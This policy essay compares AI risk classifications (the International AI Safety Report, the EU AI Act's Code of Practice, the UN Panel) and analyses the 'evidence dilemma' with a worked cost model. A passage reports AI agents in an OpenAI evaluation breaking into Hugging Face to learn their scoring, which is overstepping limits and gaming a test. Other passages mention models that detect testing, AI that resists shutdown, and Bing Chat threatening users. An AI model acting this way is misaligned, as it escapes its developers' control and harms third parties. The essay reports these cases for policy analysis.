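| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
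| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global AI research divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

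The 2025 report mostly changed the wording of the 2024 report. "Dual-use science", meaning research that can help or harm, became "biological and chemical attacks". The 2025 report also removed the cross-cutting risk factors from the chapter on risks. Their nearest counterpart is a discussion of technical and societal challenges in the chapter on risk management, where competition between developers is easier to overlook as a cause of harm.

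In the 2026 edition, malicious use kept all four of its entries, and its share of the list rose from less than a third to half. Systemic risks fell from six entries to two. One of the two, human autonomy, was new and covers worries such as the loss of critical thinking skills and reliance on AI companions.

A footnote lists bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as dropped topics. The sections on the research divide between countries and the concentration of the AI market are also gone. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the edition reviews impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", but only the first two have their own sections.

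### Was the narrowing justified?

The team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" after extensive consultation, partly to complement the UN Panel. Bengio's foreword adds that a careful review of the evidence should be especially useful at the frontier of AI capabilities because uncertainty is high there. These are good reasons. Officials have known for years that AI can be biased, and they probably need more help judging whether it can assist someone with a biological weapon.

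The rule doesn't fully explain the selection, though. In 2025 Bengio listed the well-established harms from general-purpose AI as scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliability and violations of privacy. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy but kept the others. Fakes arguably belong at the frontier because better models make more convincing ones. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. But much the same argument would keep environmental harm on the list, since the computing power behind frontier models uses growing amounts of energy and water, and in 2025 Bengio found no clear sign that this growth was slowing.

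The 2026 edition left some topics to the UN Panel, which had not yet met and might not have taken them up. The Panel's July report does cover bias, privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, but it mentions copyright mainly in passing, for example as one of several areas of law that may have to adapt to AI.

The main objection to the narrowing is that busy officials may conclude that an omitted risk is less serious. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by warning that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires action. By the same logic, omitting a risk doesn't imply that it is less serious. But many readers will see only a summary, and the title "International AI Safety Report" doesn't indicate that the report's scope has narrowed.

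This objection is plausible but still a prediction. Confirming it would require evidence that a government which relies on the Safety Report reduced its work on bias or privacy after February 2026 because of the report. A shorter report could also draw more attention to the risks it still covers without taking any from the risks it leaves out.

### What each heading suggests to a policymaker

Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that each way of describing a risk implies what would have prevented the harm. Misuse suggests changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, while an accident suggests the need for a more careful or competent engineer. If the problem is structural, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off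 the slide.

The Safety Report's category of malicious use suggests controls on users, such as identity checks, prosecution and rules that reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted people. Malfunctions suggest duties on developers, such as testing and incident reporting. Systemic risks involve no guilty user or faulty product, so they suggest social and economic measures, such as retraining workers or enforcing competition law.

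These are only tendencies. Sexual deepfakes are a form of malicious use, but one of the more promising measures Bengio and colleagues describe is for developers to remove sexual content from the training data. Controls on users also stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run a copy without supervision. A government then has to rely on the developer's earlier decisions and on society's defences, some of which are weak. In one experiment, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Labels don't help with child sexual abuse material, which is harmful even if everybody knows it is fake.

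The Uber crash shows how a heading can suggest too narrow a remedy. The three-way division would class the crash as a malfunction, and the obvious response would be better engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that more and better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also required changing the pressures on them, which governments usually do through regulation and legal liability. The malfunction heading isn't wrong, since a government can impose these as duties on developers, but it doesn't prompt readers to ask why the engineers turned off the brake.

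### A cyberattack without a malicious human

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, according to "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026).

The Safety Report puts cyberattacks under malicious use, and its evidence concerns criminals and state-linked attackers. No one has shown that any person wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the agents acted against their developer's intentions, so the break-in counts as a malfunction under the sorting rule.

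The break-in still fits neither of the two kinds of malfunction in the 2026 edition very well. "Reliability challenges" are failures such as made-up facts, flawed code and misleading advice, whereas these agents were alarmingly competent. "Loss of control" means that AI operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which seems to describe something more lasting. The UN Panel nevertheless put "loss of control" in the title of the brief it published after the break-in. The incident is perhaps best described as a malfunction that shows how loss of control could begin.

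*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a useful test of whether the break-in was systemic. It calls a harm "structural" only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Hundreds of agents took part in the break-in, but properly sealing off the evaluation would very probably have prevented it, so by this test it was not structural.

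A government that thought of AI cyberattacks only as malicious use would concentrate on who may use powerful models. Here the user was the developer itself, running the kind of safety evaluation that governments encourage, so rules on how developers contain the systems they are testing would have been more relevant. The distinction between malicious use and malfunction mattered much less for Hugging Face, since a website needs much the same defences whether or not a criminal is behind an attack.

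The case also raises the question of blame, because "malfunction" can sound as if nobody was at fault. People who work on AI risk have argued over this before. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, one reader took it to mean that negligent but unintended disasters belong somewhere between "accident" and "misuse". Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. California has taken a similar view of the break-in. Its lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

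The Safety Report has no heading for negligence. That is defensible, because an assessment explains how harm happens and courts decide who should pay for it. But the UN Panel had warned in its July report that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop", and said that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who had operational control.

### What other classifications bring out

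Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe co-wrote the paper, so the influence of the 2019 article is clear here. The main difference from the Safety Report is that they split malfunctions into mistakes and misalignment. A *mistake* is harm the AI doesn't foresee. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Misalignment* is harm the AI causes knowingly, against its developer's intent, though the paper uses "knowingly" in a very broad sense.

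The distinction between mistakes and misalignment matters because they have different remedies. Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and introducing a system in stages, can greatly reduce mistakes. For misalignment, they also want developers to treat the AI as an "untrusted insider", limiting its access and monitoring its actions. The Safety Report separates unreliability from loss of control. But a reader who remembers only the word "malfunctions" could easily think more testing would address both, even though testing is less reassuring if a model can tell it is being tested.

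Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, which introduces a bias of its own. Their plan leaves out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. A company can reasonably exclude such risks for that reason, but a government can't, and the Safety Report at least lists them under its third heading, systemic risks.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers collected from existing classifications, sorts each risk by subject and by cause. The subjects are seven domains that range from discrimination to the safety of AI systems. The causes are classified by whether a human or an AI brought about the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The Safety Report's division combines the first two questions, as if only people could act intentionally. In the repository, a risk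 can be both caused by an AI and intentional, so the Hugging Face break-in fits easily. But the repository's scheme is more complex, because three questions with two answers each make eight combinations, even without the risks that fit none of the options, and a minister is unlikely to remember them all.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has three headings much like the Safety Report's (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) but adds "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. One is the race between developers, which pressures them to deploy systems before testing them adequately. These amplifiers serve the same purpose as the interim report's cross-cutting factors, which the Safety Report moved elsewhere. Without them, a reader can go through the three headings and not notice that several of the dangers share a cause.

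*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, objects that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it. Suppose an AI model summarises patients' notes accurately every time, but the summaries leave out old allergies because the hospital asked for short ones. If doctors stop reading the full notes, a patient could die without any malfunction in the model. Nobody intended the harm either, and it comes from how one ward is organised rather than from "wide deployment across society". The three headings have no obvious place for failures in how a single organisation uses AI.

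The UN Panel groups issues by area of life rather than by how harm occurs. Its seven domains are AI science; applications in fields such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. These categories do little to explain why harm happens. The security and environment domain includes cyberattacks, loss of control, bias and electronic waste, which have little in common as problems to solve.

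However, the domains make it easier to see who is affected. The UN Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Safety Report would class this as a reliability problem. The Panel discusses it under culture, as an example of how AI works well in English and a few other widely used languages but much worse in most others. An engineer who sees a reliability problem might correct the translation, while a reader of the Panel's account is more likely to ask why people use the system for medical purposes in a language in which nobody has properly tested it.

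The UN Panel's domains can also include benefits, while the Safety Report's headings cover only harms. The Panel can therefore discuss AI that warns of crop failure alongside AI that widens the gap between rich and poor countries. The difference suits the two mandates, since governments asked the Panel to assess opportunities as well as risks.

### Which governments repeat the division?

The clearest example comes from Australia, where the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, says that people can use AI systems maliciously, that the systems can malfunction, and that they pose systemic risks. The page summarises the Safety Report and doesn't set Australian policy, so it is evidence that the wording has spread, but not that the department organises its own work this way.

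The UN Panel didn't adopt the three-way division, even though several of its members knew it from working on the Safety Report. The Panel's broader mandate is probably part of the reason.

The Australian page also shows how the division can lose detail in a short summary. The department gives one example for each heading: cyberattacks for malicious use, misleading information for malfunctions, and labour market risks for systemic risks. It presents all three as evidence that AI is "creating real-world harms", although Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations. Because misleading information is the only example of a malfunction, someone who read only this page would not learn that the category includes loss of control.

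## Systemic risk: one term with two meanings

"Systemic risks" is the easiest of the Safety Report's three headings to misread. EU law uses the same term for a different set of dangers, and both uses differ from an older meaning in finance.

Bankers use "systemic risk" to mean the risk that one failure will cause others. Suppose one bank misses a large payment that a second bank needed in order to pay a third. The missed payment can leave the second and third banks short of cash, even though both may be otherwise sound. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, defines systemic risk as the danger that one or more participants will fail to do what the others expect and so leave them unable to pay what they owe on time. The National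 Bank of Belgium defines it similarly and adds that such a failure might threaten the stability of financial markets.

During the financial crisis, the G20 governments asked for help in judging which institutions could do this kind of damage. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defined systemic risk as a disruption to financial services that comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. Under this definition, a fall in share prices that makes millions of people poorer isn't systemic unless it also disrupts a financial service, such as lending.

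Even in finance, the term is loosely defined. Most G20 members had no formal definition, and some focused mainly on the financial system while others considered the wider economy. The IMF, BIS and FSB also warned against sharply dividing institutions into systemic and non-systemic, because more of them pose a systemic risk in a crisis.

### The EU's meaning: large-scale harm from the most capable models

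Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The last condition, which is the closest the Act comes to the bankers' idea, is that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

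Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, gives an open list of systemic risks that includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content (European Union, 2024). It also names misuse and unreliability among the conditions that influence systemic risk. Malicious use and malfunctions can therefore be causes of systemic risk in EU law, while the Safety Report treats them as separate categories of risk.

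Because the law is so general, companies need practical instructions, and the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary code they can follow to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security, which according to the European Commission matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs named OpenAI's o3 as one such model at the time.

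The chapter tells a company to identify systemic risks in two ways. Whatever its model is like, the company has to assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

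The company must also look for other systemic risks, using a much longer list of examples that includes privacy, discrimination, the environment, public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power. It considers whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact and can spread at scale.

In March 2025, while the experts were still drafting the Code, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued against that extra test to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. According to the letter, once the EU has classed a model as carrying systemic risk, its provider must assess any systemic risks to health, safety, rights or society, without a further test of how severe they are. The letter cited the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law that makes very large online platforms assess "systemic risks". The final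 Code kept a test for each additional risk. So people working from the same EU law still disagreed about what "systemic risk" meant.

### The Safety Report's meaning: effects of wide deployment

In the glossary of the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This definition comes close to excluding what the EU's Act requires, which is that a risk be specific to certain capabilities.

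Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote to their introduction that "the EU AI Act uses the term differently", to mean "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models. They repeat this in the glossary. But the executive summary, which many more people will read, uses the heading "systemic risks" without this note.

Some of the same people worked on both the Safety Report and the Code, so the two meanings can't be the result of two groups failing to talk to each other. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and was one of the three chairs of the Code's safety chapter. Marietje Schaake, another of those chairs, was a senior adviser to the Safety Report, and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair, advised Bengio while the team planned the 2026 edition. The Code's drafters had to work with the Act's definition, and the Safety Report had been using its own since 2024.

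An example shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose most hospitals in a country schedule operations with the same AI model, and a faulty update stops it working everywhere at once. A banker would recognise a "single point of failure", which the CPMI defines as any point in a system whose failure brings down the whole. Under EU law, the risk could be systemic because it disrupts a critical sector, if the model is one of the most capable. It would also have been systemic under the 2025 Safety Report, but the 2026 edition no longer has a section on single points of failure, so the problem now fits most obviously under "reliability challenges", a type of malfunction.

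The 2026 edition puts another bank-like risk there. When AI agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others and grow, much as a missed payment can among banks. As a result, almost nothing under the Safety Report's "systemic risks" heading is systemic in the sense central bankers use.

### The same risks in both documents

| Risk | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 |
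|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical only) |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunctions |
| Cyber offence | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Labour market impacts | Not specified; "economic security" is on the longer list | Systemic risks |
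| Human autonomy | Not specified; "public mental health" is on the longer list | Systemic risks |

No risk is on both the EU's list of four specified systemic risks and the Safety Report's list of two. The two documents classify risks by different criteria, so they don't contradict each other. The EU considers how much harm a risk could do and whether it depends on the most capable models, while the Safety Report classifies risks by how the harm comes about. If a terrorist group used a leading model to make a pathogen, the Safety Report would call it malicious use and the EU would call it a systemic risk.

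The rows don't match perfectly. The Code includes accidents with dangerous materials. Its definition of loss of control is also easier to meet than the Safety Report's, which describes something more lasting. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face arguably meets the Code's definition, since OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably, but probably not the Safety Report's.

The two meanings come closest in the case of manipulation. The Safety Report treats manipulation mainly as something malicious people do, but adds that "at a systemic level" manipulative content could erode public trust in information. Loss of control has a similar overlap. The Safety Report's glossary includes "passive loss of control", in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI for important decisions, without any system rebelling. This seems systemic by the glossary's own definition.

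A company following the Code might have to assess job losses, because the longer list mentions economic security, but the company would first have to decide that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. This is doubtful for copywriting jobs, because cheaper models already write well enough to replace some copywriters. The argument is stronger for work that only the best models can do, such as long and complicated programming projects.

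### What a reader of both could get wrong

An EU official looking for evidence on systemic risk might turn to the Safety Report's chapter of that name. That chapter describes studies of employment, critical thinking and AI companions, but the sections on weapons and cyberattacks are elsewhere in the report. If she relied on that chapter alone, she would badly underestimate the evidence on systemic risk in the EU sense. For example, she would miss the section on biological and chemical risks, which the report places under malicious use. It describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

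The opposite mistake is to assume that EU law covers the systemic risks described in the Safety Report. A labour minister who hears that Europe makes AI developers reduce systemic risk might conclude that somebody is already responsible for job losses. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers identify each risk, judge how likely and severe it is, and keep mitigating it until it is acceptable. This procedure suits a model that gives dangerous laboratory advice, because the developer can train it to refuse or can block the answers. Applying the procedure to unemployment makes little sense, because a developer could hardly reduce that risk without making the model worse at the work customers pay for.

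A reader could also be wrong about which models matter. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and an app can make some of them lonelier without using a leading model. The Safety Report's concern applies to such an app if enough people use it, but the EU's duties on systemic risk apply only if the underlying model is in the Act's top class. The EU can put a model in that class because of its reach as well as its capabilities, so a very popular model might qualify, but many weaker models won't.

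These mistakes are predicted, not recorded, and specialists seem able to avoid them. Schwab and colleagues made "systemic risk assessment" one of the four areas in their comparison of national rules. They cited the Safety Report on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that resists shutdown, although that report classes none of these as systemic. They evidently looked for the specific risks and ignored the headings. A busy official who has read only one summary of each document is more likely to be misled.

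### Is the ambiguity useful?

Vague terms arguably help people work together. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum relied on biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it. The amateurs' maps of California emphasised trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state. Star and Griesemer called such things *boundary objects*. Each group can use a boundary object in its own way, yet it stays recognisable enough for the groups to cooperate without first agreeing on what it means.

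"Systemic risk" could work this way, because civil rights campaigners, security officials and economists can all say they want less of it. A sceptic would reply that they have agreed only on a phrase, and that their disagreement will return when somebody has to turn it into duties.

In the EU, the vague term caused trouble but may have been worth it. The AI Act's wording covers discriminatory content as well as major accidents, so legislators worried about either could support it. California's Senate Bill 53 instead uses "catastrophic risk", which would probably have appealed less to people whose main concern was discrimination. The disagreement returned in 2025, when the experts had to list the risks and the letter to Virkkunen objected to their approach. The experts still finished a usable Code, with four compulsory risks and room for others.

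The sceptics' argument is stronger in the case of the EU and the Safety Report. The museum's collectors and biologists needed the outline of California in order to work together, but it is hard to find any use EU regulators make of the Safety Report that depends on the shared term "systemic risk". Narrower terms such as "loss of control" and "cyberattack" are more useful to regulators because they describe roughly the same dangers in both documents. A regulator can use the Safety Report's evidence on cyberattacks whatever heading it appears under.

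The Safety Report could rename its third category "societal risks", similar to the "societal harms" in Britain's paper for the Bletchley summit. The change would not affect EU regulators, and the report would no longer need its footnote distinguishing its use of "systemic risks" from the EU's.

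## The evidence dilemma: the argument, a worked example and the critics

The "evidence dilemma" is an argument about timing, so it can be right or wrong, unlike the terms in the earlier sections, which name a technology and classify its dangers.

### The argument, step by step

Pieced together from the two full editions of the Safety Report, the argument runs like this:

1. The capabilities of general-purpose AI sometimes improve quickly and unexpectedly, and new risks can appear just as suddenly.
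2. Evidence about those risks takes time to collect and assess.
3. Policymakers will therefore often have to decide before they have much evidence.
4. If they act early, their measures may turn out to be ineffective, unnecessary or even harmful.
5. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm arrives, and by then it may be too late to prevent it.

The argument does not establish how cautious policymakers should be. In 2025 Bengio wrote that they must choose this for themselves, as one would expect in an assessment that makes no recommendations.

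Bengio's example of a sudden risk was cheating at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of students getting access to capable AI. The example shows how quickly a risk can grow, but teachers could respond afterwards, for instance with supervised exams, and little of the damage was permanent. The argument is much stronger for a risk that arrives quickly and does irreversible harm. A biological attack would be such a risk, although the evidence for it comes from laboratory tests and not from an actual attack.

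The second step has better support. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers retrained to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests. Anyone who relied on the tests would have missed the problem until people started using the models.

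The two editions explain the dilemma differently. In 2025 Bengio attributed it to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues attributed it to gaps in scientific understanding and to "information asymmetries", meaning that developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. For example, companies rarely disclose much about their training data, and they use more capable models internally than those they have released. The change matters because governments can require companies to disclose more, but they can do little about the pace of AI progress if they don't want to slow it down.

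The 2026 edition also gives more weight to the drawbacks of acting early. The earlier text warned of measures that might be "ineffective or unnecessary", and the 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench ineffective measures. Training-compute thresholds may become a mild example, since the size of a training run predicts a model's abilities less well than it did when legislators adopted the thresholds.

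One weakness of the argument is that the 2026 summary contrasts acting "too early" with waiting for "conclusive data". Acting too early is a mistake by definition, and hardly anyone asks for conclusive data before doing anything. Most real decisions are somewhere in between, such as whether to require incident reports this year or in three years. The 2025 wording, which contrasted "limited" with "stronger" evidence, described those decisions better.

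### Two older versions

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harmful effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Planning cities that needed fewer cars would have been cheap then, but no one knew there was any reason to.

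Collingridge and the Safety Report agree that governments lack knowledge at the early stage. Collingridge's later problem is that the technology becomes entrenched, whereas the Safety Report's is that harm may arrive before anyone is ready. The 2026 statement of the dilemma does mention entrenchment, but of bad policy rather than of technology. Both kinds of entrenchment are real, and a reader who knows only the newer version could overlook how much harder it becomes to restrict an AI system once hospitals, banks and ministries have built their work around it.

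Collingridge also recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct, since early ones will often be wrong. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly advises institutions to act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls, an approach it calls "adaptive governance". This advice is sensible, but revising a rule takes political effort, and companies that have already paid to comply with it may want to keep it.

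The second ancestor is the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The European Union has the principle in its treaties, and people proposed applying it to AI well before the Safety Report existed. *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, a 2018 column in the Gulf Times, argued that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of no harm, and that precaution would give weaker voices more influence in the debate.

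Unlike the precautionary principle, the evidence dilemma doesn't favour either action or delay. Principle 15 applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective, but in those cases governments can't use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The Safety Report's dilemma has no such conditions, and the report gives the harm that a bad policy could do roughly the same prominence as the harm that AI could do. A government that dislikes the precautionary principle can therefore accept the evidence dilemma without committing itself to anything, which probably makes the phrase easier to repeat. However, nobody can use the dilemma to decide what to do without adding some estimates of their own.

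### A worked example

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It shows which estimates matter.

Suppose a risk is real with probability *p*, and will do harm *H* if it is real and nobody acts. Acting costs *c* and, to keep things simple, removes the risk completely. A government that waits will eventually learn whether the risk is real and act only if it is, but by then a share *s* of the harm will already have happened.

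- Acting now costs *c*.
- Waiting costs, on average, *p*(*sH* + *c*).

Let *p* be 0.1, *H* 1,000, *c* 20 and *s* 0.3, with the costs in millions of dollars. Acting now costs 20. Waiting costs 0.1 × (300 + 20), which is 32. So acting now is better, even though there is a 90% chance that the measure will prove unnecessary.

As a third option, the government could spend 2 on gathering evidence sooner, for example by testing models and collecting incident reports, and act if the evidence shows that the risk is real. If this cuts the share of harm that happens before it acts from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × (50 + 20) = 9, less than half the cost of acting now.

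The result depends heavily on how much of the harm would happen before a waiting government acted:

| Share of harm that happens first if the government waits (*s*) | Act now | Wait | Gather evidence first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| 0.10 | 20 | 12 | 9 | Gather evidence |
| 0.18 | 20 | 20 | 9 | Gather evidence |
| 0.30 | 20 | 32 | 9 | Gather evidence |
| 0.60 | 20 | 62 | 9 | Gather evidence |

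If a risk develops slowly and is easy to see, waiting is the best choice, and gathering extra evidence is a small waste. If gathering evidence is impossible, the government should act now when *s* is above 0.18 and wait when it is below. In this pure form of the dilemma, the right choice depends on a fact about the risk that the phrase "evidence dilemma" leaves out.

Gathering evidence first is not always the better choice. If the 2 million cut the share only from 0.3 to 0.2, the total would be 24, and the government would do better to act at once. This may be true of a risk that emerges suddenly, because there is little to observe until most of the damage is done.

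The choice does not require a precise estimate of the probability. With the original numbers, gathering evidence has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between about 1% and 26%. Two experts with estimates in that range could differ by a factor of 20 and still agree on what to do next. This is useful because Bengio reported in 2025 that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI, with some thinking it implausible and others likely.

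The model overstates the case for early action in one respect, because it assumes that the measure works. If the measure prevents only half of the harm still to come, acting now costs 20 plus an expected 50 in remaining harm, or 70, while waiting costs 67. If the government also used the delay to learn how to make the measure fully effective, waiting would cost only 32. Ineffective measures, a concern raised in the Safety Report, can therefore make waiting the better choice, and for some AI risks nobody yet knows how well the available safeguards work.

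The model also leaves out who bears the losses. Companies bear most of the cost of a new rule, while the public bears most of the harm it is meant to prevent. The model also treats a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100, which many people would reject if the 1,000 stood for a catastrophe.

### Does demanding evidence delay the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that waits may never find out the truth, whereas in the model it eventually does. They criticize the demand that AI regulation meet a high standard of evidence before it begins. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, so governments that wait for it before requiring companies to be open will wait a long time.

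In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. No law required it to, and a report wouldn't have helped its public image. Researchers lost a chance to learn from a harmless failure before a more capable system failed in a similar way.

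Casper and colleagues add that the published evidence is biased in ways that tend to hide risks. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about language models' openly prejudiced statements than about subtler associations. Past success can also give false reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. Industry also pays for much of the research. In the model's terms, these biases make *s* larger than it looks, because a government that relies on a distorted record will notice the harm later than it expects.

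They also compare calls for evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Journalists, including Hiscott (2025) in *Smokescreen*, have made the same argument.

The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that those who make such demands about AI are wrong. When a cancer doctor urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence", the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry was denying evidence that existed, whereas the evidence for some AI risks really is thin.

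*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines comments sent to US federal agencies about AI policy. Commenters from universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law than other commenters. This is mildly reassuring about one formal channel for supplying evidence to governments, but a count of citations doesn't show whom officials listened to, and it can't include studies that companies never published.

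Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help governments get the missing evidence.

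The paper lists 15 goals of this kind. Governments could set up AI institutes, require companies to register their most advanced models and report serious incidents, have independent experts assess the risks, and protect whistleblowers. They could also require developers to document their security measures, their use of computing power and their procedures for shutting a system down. By the paper's count, the EU fully met nine of the goals in February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States each met one, by having a national institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it covered let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

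Casper and colleagues answer the objection that this paperwork would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it voluntarily. The model also gives a rough limit on the burden. Gathering evidence remains better than acting at once as long as its burden is below 13, more than six times the original figure. This holds only if the evidence arrives in time to prevent most of the harm, and documents would not help prevent it if nobody in government had the expertise to read them.

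A second reply is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but only because the information produced by the process rules had persuaded people. Their answer is mostly convincing, though a regulator with a staff and a budget can also develop an interest in having more to regulate.

### Policy that produces evidence

Casper and colleagues' main target is a 2024 article in which Stanford University researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's proposed milestones were vague and that five of its authors had company ties that the article did not disclose.

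The two groups were closer on the central question than this suggests. The article applied its high standard only to highly committal policies, and requiring developers to register a model is hardly one. Casper and Bommasani had also both helped to write the Safety Report. The groups differed mainly in emphasis. An official who read only the 2024 article might conclude that the next step was more research, while one who read Casper and colleagues would conclude that it was a disclosure law.

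By the following June, the difference was smaller still. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That month he also asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the evidence dilemma in full and treats the gaps in the evidence as a reason to adopt policies that fill them. It recommends public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. All four resemble items on the list of 15.

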